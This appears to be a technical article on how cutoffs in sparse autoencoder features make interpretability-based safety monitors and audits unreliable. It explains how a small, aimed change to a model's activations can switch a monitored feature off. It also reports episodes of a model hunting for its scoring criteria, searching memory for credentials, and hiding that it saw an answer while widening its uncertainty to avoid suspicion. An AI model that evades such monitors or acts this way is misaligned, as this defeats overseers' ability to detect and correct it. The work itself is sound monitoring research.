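# Threshold artifacts in sparse dictionary features used as safety monitors

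## What sparse features are and how they are used to watch a model

A sparse dictionary feature is a learned direction in an AI model's internal activity, with a number for how strongly that direction is present at a given moment. Ideally, each direction stands for a single concept, such as a place name, a programming error or an attempt to deceive. Researchers get these features by training a second, much simpler network to represent each snapshot of the model's activity as a short list of active features from a dictionary of many thousands. AI developers have used features with labels like "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass" to look for misbehaviour that a model's written output might not show.

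A feature is on the list only if its score passes a cutoff, so a very small change in the model's activity can add or remove it. If this switch looks meaningful but the model has hardly changed, it is a threshold artifact, and people who rely on a feature-based monitor or audit can mistake it for a finding.

### From neurons to directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a long list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector, through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units called neurons that processes one token at a time. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. Researchers can record activations at any of these points, but people can't interpret the raw numbers directly.

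The single neuron is the obvious thing to study, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* recounts the best-known example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. For example, the values of two neurons can be plotted as a point on a plane, with each neuron as an axis and three concepts as arrows from the origin, 120 degrees apart. With three concepts and only two neurons, at least one neuron has to respond to more than one concept. The network can still tell the concepts apart as long as few of them occur together. On this account, the right things to look for are the directions rather than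 the individual neurons.

Researchers now disagree about how much superposition there is. Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence, much of which came from the image model InceptionV1. Researchers could interpret almost no neurons in that model's last layer. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, they could easily interpret 99 to 100% of them. For language models, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for describing the model as learned features are. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the model's state. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in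 Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to seemingly unrelated questions about a password cracker and a Gospel author, but it adds the same name, "John", in both cases.

If these results generalize, learned dictionaries may be less necessary than most researchers assumed. The results would not change how a dictionary behaves when it is used in a monitor.

### Encoding, decoding and transcoding

The standard tool for finding directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace it back to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning, where the aim is to describe a signal as a sum of a few elements from a large stock. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a suite of SAEs on the open Qwen3 models and give the two steps in their usual form. The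 encoder turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into feature values:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

The decoder turns the feature values back into an approximate activation vector:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Each feature has one row of $W_{\text{enc}}$. The feature's encoder score is the dot product of that row and $\mathbf{x}$, plus a constant. The selection rule $\sigma$ then sets most scores to zero and keeps the rest. He et al. use JumpReLU, which has a learned cutoff for each feature. Another common rule, TopK, keeps the $k$ highest scores at each token. Each feature also has one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is its direction in the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by that feature's value and adds up the results.

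Training pulls in two opposite ways. The loss that He and colleagues minimise is

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0$$

where the left-hand term measures how badly the SAE reconstructs the vector, the right-hand term counts the active features, and $\lambda$ sets the price of each one. For Qwen3-1.7B they trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features, with targets of 80 or 160 active features per token. At 80 out of 16,000, one feature in 200 is active and the other 199 have the value zero. Nothing in the loss mentions concepts. The hope is that a network forced to describe text with so few pieces will settle on pieces that mean something.

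The reconstruction is never exact. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) replaced the real MLP output in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with the output of an SAE that used a TopK rule with 32 active features. The model's prediction error rose by 1.6%. That increase is small, but a monitor that reads only the features misses whatever the reconstruction leaves out.

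A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure as an SAE but a different target. An SAE learns to reproduce its input vector, while a transcoder takes the input of a model component, normally an MLP, and learns to predict the component's output. So an SAE describes a state of the model, and a transcoder imitates one step of its computation through a few active features. But a transcoder is tied to a particular component, whereas an SAE can work directly on the residual stream. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, compared the two on Pythia-410M, another small open model. They examined 50 random features from each without knowing which method each came from, and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. The difference is too small to show that either method's features are easier to interpret, and about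 a fifth of all the features had no clear pattern.

### How a feature gets its label

Training produces features that are numbered but not labeled. To label one, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages where the feature is most active, and look for what they have in common. Tens of thousands of features are too many to label by hand, so a language model usually does it. Paulo and colleagues showed an explainer model 40 short passages per feature, with the active tokens highlighted. They then tested each label by having a scoring model use it alone to predict where the feature would be active. For SAE features on Gemma 2 2B, the scoring model was right about 76% of the time when it judged whole passages, compared with 50% for guessing.

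Safety features are no easier to label. *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) labelled 1,758 features in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct that relate to pornography, politics, violence and terror. It scored each label by how well a model could predict the feature's activity from it, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The SAEs used a TopK rule, and the setting that produced the most safety features, with 200 features active per token, had an average score of 0.29. Labels of this quality can point a person to texts worth reading, but they do not define the features.

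Paulo and colleagues drew their passages from ten bands of activation strength, from weakest to strongest, and found that the labels became less accurate as activations got smaller. On Pythia-160M, accuracy fell more steeply for SAEs than for transcoders. A label written only from the strongest examples should do no better, since the explainer never sees a weak one. A feature whose top passages all concern theft may also respond faintly to shops, locks or apologies. With a fixed cutoff, a feature about to switch off is near its lowest active value, so threshold flips happen where its label is least reliable.

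### Monitors, audits and attribution graphs

The most direct use of features is a running monitor, which raises an alarm when a feature linked to bad behaviour becomes strongly active. Anthropic describes one in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on tests and risks published with the model. The company trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and picked out features for a prepared list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, awareness of being tested, and reward hacking (gaming the scoring of a task). During the later stages of training, it regularly sampled transcripts, took the highest value each feature reached in each one, and flagged transcripts where this value was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters, and staff read the most worrying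 ones.

The pipeline found real episodes. A "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for its scoring criteria, which it eventually found. In another case, a bug in the training setup left the model without a tool to delete files it had to delete, so it emptied them instead. A "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" feature was active while it planned this. The pipeline also caught many irrelevant cases, and Anthropic had to remove clusters where the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction in which a character invoked it. A deception feature may track deception as a topic, so someone still has to read the transcript to check whether the model itself is deceiving anyone.

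Even an accurate label doesn't show how a feature affects behaviour. In one episode, the model searched for login credentials in the memory of a running program while a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. When Anthropic amplified that feature, the model did this less and refused more often. Anthropic interprets such features as representing both the act and a negative judgement of it.

An audit compares which features are active in two conditions: a prompt and its reworded version, an honest and a dishonest answer, or a model before and after training. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a typical set of measures. Let $A_0$ be the set of features active on the original prompt and $A_v$ the set active on the changed one. The overlap is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. The newly active fraction is the share of $A_v$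 not in $A_0$, and the inactive fraction is the share of $A_0$ missing from $A_v$. If each prompt has 100 active features and 60 are common to both, the overlap is 60/140, or 0.43, and both fractions are 0.40.

These numbers all depend on whether a feature is on or off, regardless of how strongly it is active. The same is true of the method Weng and colleagues use to search for safety features. They take a text about violence, for example, have a language model write a near copy without the violence, and count how often a feature is on for the original and off for the copy. A feature that drops from a very high value to zero counts the same as one that drops just below its cutoff.

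Auditors also draw conclusions from features that are inactive. In one episode in the Claude Mythos Preview card, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, wrote a search that was too broad, and saw the answer to its task. It submitted the number without disclosing this, and widened its stated uncertainty to avoid looking suspicious. Anthropic notes that "no concerning features were active" when the model wrote the search, and takes this as a sign that the breach was an accident. That may well be right, especially since features for cheating and privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. But the inactivity is weaker evidence than the strong activity, which is far from any cutoff, because a zero could mean either that the concept was absent or that its score fell slightly short.

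Using features to compare models is even harder. Anthropic tried to explain how training had changed Claude Mythos Preview's misbehaviour, but had trouble linking the changes to particular features, partly because a feature's effect on behaviour often changed during training too.

An attribution graph goes a step further and traces which features influence which. Dunefsky and colleagues show how to compute the links with transcoders. The contribution of an earlier feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ at the same token is

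$$z_i \,\left(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_j\right)$$

where $z_i$ is the value of feature $i$ on this text, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its decoder direction, and $\mathbf{e}_j$ is the encoder row of feature $j$. The part in brackets is fixed once training is over; only $z_i$ depends on the text. To build a graph, one starts from a feature of interest, finds the earlier features that contribute most to it, repeats the step for each of those, and drops the weak links along the way. If $z_i$ is zero, every link that starts at feature $i$ is zero too, so one flip can remove a whole branch. Anthropic used attribution graphs alongside SAE features in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

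Anthropic's practice has changed since then. For Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, the company ran trained probes on every transcript during most of the later training. A probe is a small classifier that scores one concept, typically without selecting among thousands of features. Anthropic followed up the flagged cases mainly with natural language autoencoders, which translate an activation vector into a written description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) had introduced the method the month before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 relies on the same method to analyze the model's internals. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, argues that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes methods that inspect activations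 directly more urgent. Sparse features remain one of the main ways to do that and, unlike probes and natural language autoencoders, they depend on an active list.

In a monitor or an audit, the SAE only reads the model's activity, and the model continues to use the full vector $\mathbf{x}$ whether or not a feature is active. Suppose a deception feature has the value 3 on one prompt and 0 on a reworded version. Its encoder score may have collapsed because the model's state no longer points in that direction. Or the score may have fallen only to 2.8, just below a cutoff of 2.9, with almost no difference in what the model computes. The list of active features is the same in both cases. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) points out that any sparse SAE needs such a cutoff. Every use of sparse features therefore raises the question of whether the model changed when a feature turned off,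 or only the SAE's description of it.

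## How a cutoff turns a small change into a switch

An encoder score can't jump: a small change in the activation vector always produces a small change in the score. With $\mathbf{e}_j$ for feature $j$'s encoder row and $b_j$ for its constant, the score is

$$u_j = \mathbf{e}_j\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_j$$

All abrupt changes in a sparse feature come from the next step, where the selection rule turns the score $u_j$ into the feature's value $f_j$. The four common rules are ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK. They differ in where the cutoff lies and in how the value changes as the score crosses it.

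### ReLU and the shrinkage problem

Early SAEs for language models used the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive scores and replaces negative ones with zero:

$$f_j = \max(u_j,\,0)$$

The cutoff is zero for every feature. A score of 0.01 gives a value of 0.01, and a score of −0.01 gives 0. The feature's value is therefore already close to zero when it switches off.

ReLU leaves too many features on. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature whose score is high when its concept is present and low, but not always negative, when the concept is absent. ReLU keeps all the low positive scores. Lowering the constant $b_j$ until those scores fall below zero removes them, but it also subtracts the same amount from every genuine activation. The L1 penalty, the usual way to make a ReLU SAE sparse, has a similar effect. It penalises the sum of the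 feature values during training, so larger values incur a larger penalty and training shrinks them all. On Pythia-70M, a small open model, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that ReLU SAEs with this penalty lost up to about 25% of the features' magnitude at around 22 active features per token.

A short calculation shows why correcting shrinkage introduces a jump. In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) derive the common selection rules as solutions to the same problem with different penalties. For one feature with score $u > 0$, the problem is to find the value $v \ge 0$ that minimises $\tfrac12(v-u)^2$ plus a penalty. If the penalty is $\lambda v$, the solution is $v = u - \lambda$, or zero when $u$ is smaller than $\lambda$, so every surviving value is too low by $\lambda$.

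Now let the penalty be a flat $\lambda$ for any value above zero, however large. If the feature stays on, shrinking it doesn't reduce the penalty, so $v = u$ and the total loss is $\lambda$. If it turns off, the loss is $\tfrac12u^2$. Staying on gives the lower loss when $u$ exceeds $\sqrt{2\lambda}$. As $u$ crosses that point, $v$ jumps from 0 to $\sqrt{2\lambda}$. A designer who uses this penalty to get few active features with accurate values also gets this jump.

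### JumpReLU and its learned threshold

JumpReLU puts this into practice with a separate threshold $\theta_j > 0$ for each feature:

$$f_j = \begin{cases} u_j & \text{if } u_j > \theta_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A JumpReLU feature outputs its score unchanged above the threshold $\theta_j$ and outputs zero even just below it. Its smallest active value is therefore about $\theta_j$, which may be large.

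The threshold $\theta_j$ is hard to train. Training normally computes how the loss would change if a parameter moved slightly, then moves the parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. But moving $\theta_j$ slightly changes nothing for a given activation vector unless that vector's score lies exactly at the threshold, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues get around this by looking at the average loss over all text. If the threshold rises a little, some small share of tokens will have scores that it overtakes, so the average does change smoothly. They derive its slope:

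$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial\theta_j} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[I_j(\mathbf{x}) \,\big|\, u_j = \theta_j\big] - \lambda\Big)\,p_j(\theta_j), \qquad I_j(\mathbf{x}) = 2\theta_j\,\mathbf{d}_j\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the feature's decoder direction and $p_j(\theta_j)$ is the density of scores at the threshold, meaning how often they fall very close to it. The first term in the brackets is the increase in reconstruction error from dropping a borderline feature, averaged over the tokens where it is borderline. The second term, $\lambda$, is the reduction in the sparsity penalty from having one fewer active feature.

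They estimate this slope from a batch of examples using a straight-through estimator. The SAE computes its output with the real jump, but the training software calculates updates using an invented slope in a narrow window around the threshold. Only examples whose scores fall inside that window contribute to the estimate. The window was 0.001 wide, in activations scaled so that their mean square was 1, and He and colleagues used the same width for their Qwen3 SAEs.

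This makes it risky to read meaning into the on-off state. Training moves the threshold until the bracket reaches zero, which happens when keeping or dropping the feature at the cutoff makes no difference, on average, to the loss. The threshold also stops moving if no scores fall near it. Nothing in the loss rewards an empty zone around the threshold, and the count of active features gives no gradient to the encoder rows, which are trained only to reconstruct. Any gap between clear cases of "on" and clear cases of "off" therefore has to come from the data.

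The jump performed well on the measures designers cared about. On Gemma 2 9B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU reconstructions were at least as good as those of TopK at the same number of active features. Five human raters judged 405 features and found them about equally interpretable across methods. None of these tests measured whether a feature stays on when its input changes slightly.

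### TopK and BatchTopK

TopK has no threshold parameter, only a fixed number of places, $k$:

$$f_j = \begin{cases} u_j & \text{if } u_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ highest scores} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The TopK rule goes back to *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013), which used it to classify images. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) brought it to large language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, and their largest dictionary, for GPT-4, had 16 million features. They wanted to avoid the L1 penalty and the shrinkage it causes, and to set the number of active features directly. TopK enforces sparsity itself, so the main training loss is just the reconstruction error. They also cite as a benefit that TopK sets small activations to zero, which made randomly chosen examples of a feature more consistent in meaning.

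The cutoff is now the $k$-th highest score on the token. It may be 2 on one token and 6 on the next, so a feature can be active with a low score on one token and inactive with a higher score on another. Because the number of active features is fixed, one can become active only if another becomes inactive.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, let the number of active features vary between tokens instead of fixing it at $k$. For a batch of $n$ tokens, their rule keeps the $n \times k$ highest scores in the whole batch, so a complex token can have more active features than a simple one. In one of their SAEs, some tokens had a single active feature and others had more than 80. On GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK gave better reconstructions than TopK with the same average number of active features.

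But it also means that a feature's state on one token depends on which other tokens share the batch. That would be a strange property for a monitor, and Bussmann and colleagues remove it after training. They take the smallest selected value in each of a number of batches and average these to get a single threshold $\theta$. The SAE then works like a JumpReLU SAE in which every feature has the same threshold.

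In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), this procedure gave six SAEs thresholds between 0.741 and 0.787. Since $\theta$ is an average, the cutoff in a single training batch could be slightly higher or lower. Even with the same text and weights, an audit that leaves the SAE in training mode can therefore find different active features from one that uses the fixed threshold.

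The choice of $k$ in TopK and BatchTopK affects what the features represent as well as how many are active. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data built from 50 known concepts, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE with 11 active features recovered the concepts, but with 5, every feature was a mixture of concepts, and the mixtures reconstructed the data better than the true concepts did under the same limit (a squared error of 2.73 against 4.88). From further tests on Gemma 2 2B, they conclude that most SAEs in common use have too few active features. They give the example of a "French poetry" feature that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together. If the encoder row has the same mixture, a passing mention of Harry Potter lowers the score for French poetry and could push it under the cutoff.

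### The margin and the smallest change that flips a feature

The margin $m_j$ measures how far a feature is from changing state. It is positive for active features and negative for inactive ones. In the table, $u_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th highest score at the token and $u_{(k+1)}$ is the next highest.

| Rule | What sets the cutoff | Value just above it | Margin $m_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Always zero | Close to 0 | $u_j$ |
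| JumpReLU | A learned threshold for each feature | About $\theta_j$ | $u_j - \theta_j$ |
| TopK | The other scores at the same token | About $u_{(k)}$ | $u_j - u_{(k+1)}$ if active, $u_j - u_{(k)}$ if inactive |
| BatchTopK, after training | One threshold for the whole dictionary | About $\theta$ | $u_j - \theta$ |

Suppose the activation vector changes from $\mathbf{x}$ to $\mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\delta}$, because someone reworded the prompt, rounded the model's weights or edited its activity on purpose. The score changes by $\mathbf{e}_j\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}$. With a fixed cutoff, the feature flips when this change is opposite in sign to the margin and larger in size. A dot product can never exceed the product of the two lengths, so

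$$|m_j| \;\le\; |\mathbf{e}_j\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}| \;\le\; \|\mathbf{e}_j\|\,\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\| \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \|\boldsymbol{\delta}\| \;\ge\; \frac{|m_j|}{\|\mathbf{e}_j\|}$$

No shorter change can flip the feature. A change of exactly this length reaches the cutoff if it points along the encoder row when the feature is off, or in the opposite direction when it is on. The cutoff is a flat surface in activation space, and the formula gives the distance from $\mathbf{x}$ to that surface.

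Suppose a feature has a threshold of 5.00, and its encoder row and decoder direction both have length 1. It scores 5.05 on one prompt and 4.95 on a reworded version. Under JumpReLU, the feature's value drops from 5.05 to 0, while under ReLU with no threshold it drops only to 4.95. The activation vector may have moved by as little as 0.10, but the JumpReLU feature's contribution to the reconstruction has moved by 5.05, about 50 times as far. This ratio has no upper limit. If the score had gone from 5.001 to 4.999, the ratio would be about 2,500.

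ReLU features can flip too. If a ReLU feature's constant is lower by 5, its value goes from 0.05 to 0 on the same two prompts, and a measure that only counts which features are on shows the same loss. But the ReLU value of 0.05 looks negligible, while a JumpReLU value of 5.05 looks like strong activity unless the reader knows that the threshold is 5.00.

Under TopK, a feature can turn off without any change in its own score. Suppose $k$ is 2 and the three highest scores are 7.00, 5.05 and 5.00, so the first two features are on. If rewording the prompt raises only the third score, by 0.10, the second feature's output drops from 5.05 to 0 and the third's rises from 0 to 5.10. An auditor who sees only the list of active features might report that the second feature's concept disappeared from the model's activity, even though it is as strong as before.

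For this reason the flip distance under TopK depends on pairs of features. An active feature $j$ can't leave the list until some inactive feature $c$ overtakes it, and the gap between them changes by $(\mathbf{e}_j - \mathbf{e}_c)\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}$. By the same argument as before, no change can remove $j$ if it is shorter than

$$\min_{c \text{ inactive}}\; \frac{u_j - u_c}{\|\mathbf{e}_j - \mathbf{e}_c\|}$$

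TopK is steadier than JumpReLU when all scores fall by the same proportion. If every score at a token falls by 2%, the ranking stays the same and no feature flips. The same drop would take a JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 5.00 from 5.05 to 4.949, switching it off.

### Flips from random noise

Most changes in a model's activity don't point straight at a cutoff. A simple stand-in for them is Gaussian noise, where each coordinate of $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is an independent random number with standard deviation $s$. The change in the score is then also Gaussian, with standard deviation $s\|\mathbf{e}_j\|$, and for a fixed cutoff

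$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m_j|}{s\,\|\mathbf{e}_j\|}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A feature exactly at the cutoff flips half the time. In the example with a margin of 0.05 and a row of length 1, noise with $s = 0.02$ flips the feature 0.6% of the time, $s = 0.05$ flips it 16% of the time, and $s = 0.5$ flips it 46% of the time.

The same noise has a larger effect under TopK, because the competitor's score moves as well. If the two encoder rows are orthogonal unit vectors, the standard deviation of the gap between the scores is $\sqrt2$ times that of a single score. With a gap of 0.05 and $s = 0.05$, a given competitor overtakes the feature 24% of the time, and many competitors may be close behind.

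Random noise is a much less efficient way to flip a feature than a change aimed along its encoder row. In a model with 4,096 activation coordinates, such as Llama 3.1 8B, noise with $s = 0.05$ has a total length of about 3.2 and typically moves the score by about 0.05. An aimed change moves the score by the same amount with a length of 0.05, which is 64 times shorter. So a feature may be quite robust to rounding errors and still be easy to switch off for someone who knows its encoder row.

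The flip rate across many texts depends on how many scores are near the cutoff. Averaging the formula above over all scores gives, for small noise and a fixed cutoff,

$$\text{share of tokens with a flip} \;\approx\; 0.80\; s\,\|\mathbf{e}_j\|\; p_j(\theta_j)$$

The density $p_j(\theta_j)$ also appears in the gradient used to train a JumpReLU threshold, so the training signal is strongest where small disturbances cause the most flips.

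### How crowded the cutoff is

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, measured this at layer 31 of Gemma-3-27B, using a public SAE from Google with 16,384 features and JumpReLU thresholds. Karne ran 3,600 short texts in English, Russian and Serbian (in two scripts) through the model and recorded the active features at the last token of each. This gave 80,578 pairs of a text and an active feature, or about 22 active features per text.

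The median active feature had a score 1.67 times its threshold, and 11.6% of active features scored within 10% of their thresholds. Karne takes this as evidence that the active features are "genuinely engaged" and that threshold noise plays little part.

That reading is fair for Karne's purpose, which was to compare whole sets of features between languages. The median feature would turn off only if its score fell by 40%. But 11.6% of 22 features is between two and three per text. If every score fell by 9%, those features would all turn off, and the overlap between the old and new active sets would drop from 1 to about 0.88, even though the text still contained the same concepts. The median feature's wide margin doesn't protect a monitor that depends on one of these borderline features.

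The figure also counts only active features that are close to switching off, not inactive features that are close to switching on. Each of these tokens has over 16,000 inactive features, so if even one in a thousand were just under its threshold, there would be 16 of them, several times the number just above. Karne doesn't report the actual share. It's also unclear whether 10% is the right distance to use, since that depends on how far scores move when a text changes in a way that shouldn't matter.

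Karne's numbers also show why a feature's value is hard to judge without its threshold. The thresholds in this SAE ranged from 201 to 5,198, with a median of 339. A value of 520, close to the median for active features, is well above the cutoff for a typical feature, just above it for a feature with a threshold of 500, and impossible for one with a threshold of 5,000. Someone reading a monitor's logs can't tell these cases apart if the logs contain only values.

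TopK cutoffs can be much more crowded. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the gap between the lowest score kept and the highest score dropped in a TopK SAE trained on a one-layer language model. The median gap was 0.0001 and the 99th percentile was 0.0006, so a very small margin decided the last place on almost every token. This SAE kept 256 of only 2,048 features, which packs many scores near the cutoff. A sparser SAE should have wider gaps. These small gaps matter only for features with scores near the cutoff, not the strongest ones.

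### Adding noise during training

If small disturbances flip features, training the SAE with disturbances might teach it to keep important scores away from the cutoff. Baker and Li's experiments are relevant, although they were trying to get more general features. In a variational SAE, the encoder produces a mean and a spread for each feature, draws a random score from that distribution, and only then applies the selection rule. The noise can therefore change which features are selected as well as their values.

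Their main result is the overlap between the sets of features that were active when the same token was run through one trained SAE twice, with fresh noise each time. For TopK, the overlap was between 0.075 and 0.29, depending on how much noise training started with. Two random selections of 256 features would have an overlap of 0.067. The two runs therefore shared between about 36 and 116 of their 256 active features, compared with 32 expected by chance.

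The SAEs did not learn to make their selections robust to noise. In one SAE, only 29% of the features selected in a noisy run were among the 256 with the highest means, and 24% had a mean of zero and were selected only because of the noise. The noisy SAEs also explained less of the variance in the activations, between 25% and 75%, compared with 90% for an ordinary TopK SAE.

JumpReLU did better, with overlaps of about 0.71 to 0.72 across most of the noise levels. This is probably because a JumpReLU feature has to cross only its own threshold, while a TopK feature has to outscore hundreds of others whose scores are all changing at random. At the highest noise levels, however, noise pushed JumpReLU scores below their thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds, and the number of active features fell to 122 against a target of 256.

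Without the added noise, a TopK SAE selects exactly the same features every time it processes the same activation vector, so these numbers don't estimate how unstable ordinary SAEs are. Even the smallest noise in the study was 80 to 540 times the typical gap at the cutoff, so heavy scrambling was to be expected. The study covers one layer of one very small model at a single, unusually dense setting. It does show that adding noise before a TopK selection is not an easy way to get a stable active set, but it leaves open whether much weaker noise, closer to the size of real disturbances, would work better.

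### Removing the jump with an elastic-net penalty

Chaudhry and colleagues propose to do without the jump. They go back to ReLU and change the penalty, using a version of the elastic net, a method from classical statistics that adds the squares of the values to the L1 term. The loss for one activation vector (leaving out the decoder's constant) is

$$\tfrac12\|\mathbf{x} - D\mathbf{h}\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_i w_i|h_i| \;+\; \lambda_2\|\mathbf{h}\|_2^2$$

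where $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of feature values and $D$ the dictionary. The weights $w_i$ deal with shrinkage: features that have been active a lot get a small weight, and features that have hardly been active get a large one. The squared term is there for stability. Chaudhry and colleagues prove that if $\mathbf{h}^\dagger(\mathbf{x})$ is the list of values that minimises this loss for a fixed dictionary and fixed weights, then

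$$\|\mathbf{h}^\dagger(\mathbf{x}_1) - \mathbf{h}^\dagger(\mathbf{x}_2)\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\sqrt{2\lambda_2}}\,\|\mathbf{x}_1 - \mathbf{x}_2\|_2$$

The proof writes down the condition for a minimum at each of the two inputs and subtracts one from the other. With $\Delta\mathbf{h}$ and $\Delta\mathbf{x}$ for the two differences, this leads to

$$\|D\,\Delta\mathbf{h}\|^2 + 2\lambda_2\|\Delta\mathbf{h}\|^2 \;\le\; \|\Delta\mathbf{x}\|\,\|D\,\Delta\mathbf{h}\|$$

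For any value of $\|D\,\Delta\mathbf{h}\|$, the right side exceeds the first term on the left by at most $\tfrac14\|\Delta\mathbf{x}\|^2$. So $2\lambda_2\|\Delta\mathbf{h}\|^2$ is at most $\tfrac14\|\Delta\mathbf{x}\|^2$, which rearranges to the bound.

Unlike the jump in JumpReLU or TopK, this limits how far the feature values can move for a given change in the activation. The limit is loose in practice. The setting used on Llama 3.1 8B, $\lambda_2 = 10^{-4}$, allows the values to move about 35 times as far as the activation vector.

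The bound also applies to the ideal values, which a real SAE doesn't compute. It estimates them with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU, and this estimate is continuous with or without the squared term because ReLU is continuous. Continuity prevents jumps in value, but a feature can still go from 0.01 to zero, and an audit that counts active features will still record a change. Continuity would therefore be a real improvement over JumpReLU for a monitor that uses feature values, but it may not help an audit based on active sets.

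The elastic-net SAE is considerably less accurate than TopK, at least on the larger model. On Pythia-70M with about 32 active features, it explained 72% of the variance and TopK explained 76%. On Llama 3.1 8B, it explained 20% compared with TopK's 51% at about 32 active features, and 47% compared with 66% at about 128. It left fewer features permanently inactive on Llama, 55% instead of 88% at the sparser setting, but Chaudhry and colleagues trained the TopK SAEs without the extra loss term that normally revives such features. Gao and colleagues used that term and a better starting point for the encoder, and only 7% of the features in their 16-million-feature dictionary were inactive. The elastic-net experiments measure reconstruction, inactive features and the geometry of the dictionary, but not how often features flip when the input changes slightly, which is the test that would matter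 most for a monitor.

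## Features that drop out when a text is reworded

Rewording a text is the most direct test of how often features flip in practice. It changes the words, the tokens and the activation vector but keeps the meaning, so a feature that represents the meaning should stay active. A feature drops out if it is active on the original text and inactive on the reworded one.

### Measuring feature sensitivity

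Feature sensitivity is the probability that an active feature stays active under rewording. Let $A_i(x)$ be 1 if feature $i$ is active on text $x$ and 0 if it isn't, and let $\text{Para}(x)$ be the possible paraphrases of $x$. Then

$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{x:\,A_i(x)=1}\; P_{x'\sim\text{Para}(x)}\big[A_i(x')=1\big]$$

For example, if a feature is active on 10 texts with three paraphrases each, and it is still active on 24 of the 30 paraphrases, its sensitivity is 0.8.

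Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, estimated how reliably thousands of features activate on similar texts, which is a looser test than using paraphrases. For each feature, they collected 15 passages that activated it, including the ten that activated it most strongly. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten similar passages, and they counted how many activated the feature. The method doesn't use the feature's label, so a bad label can't cause a low score.

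A JumpReLU SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about a million features, had 1,347 that were easy to interpret. Most of these were active on more than half of the new passages, but 82 were active on half or fewer, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. The new passages themselves don't seem to be the cause. Human raters who didn't know where each passage came from judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from that feature's real examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of the real examples.

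These scores probably make the SAE look better than it is, because Tian and colleagues left out features that were active fewer than 15 times in two million tokens and features that often switched off when a passage was shortened. In the million-feature SAEs, these exclusions removed 79% of the features they had sampled. A feature for a rare kind of misbehaviour could easily be among those removed.

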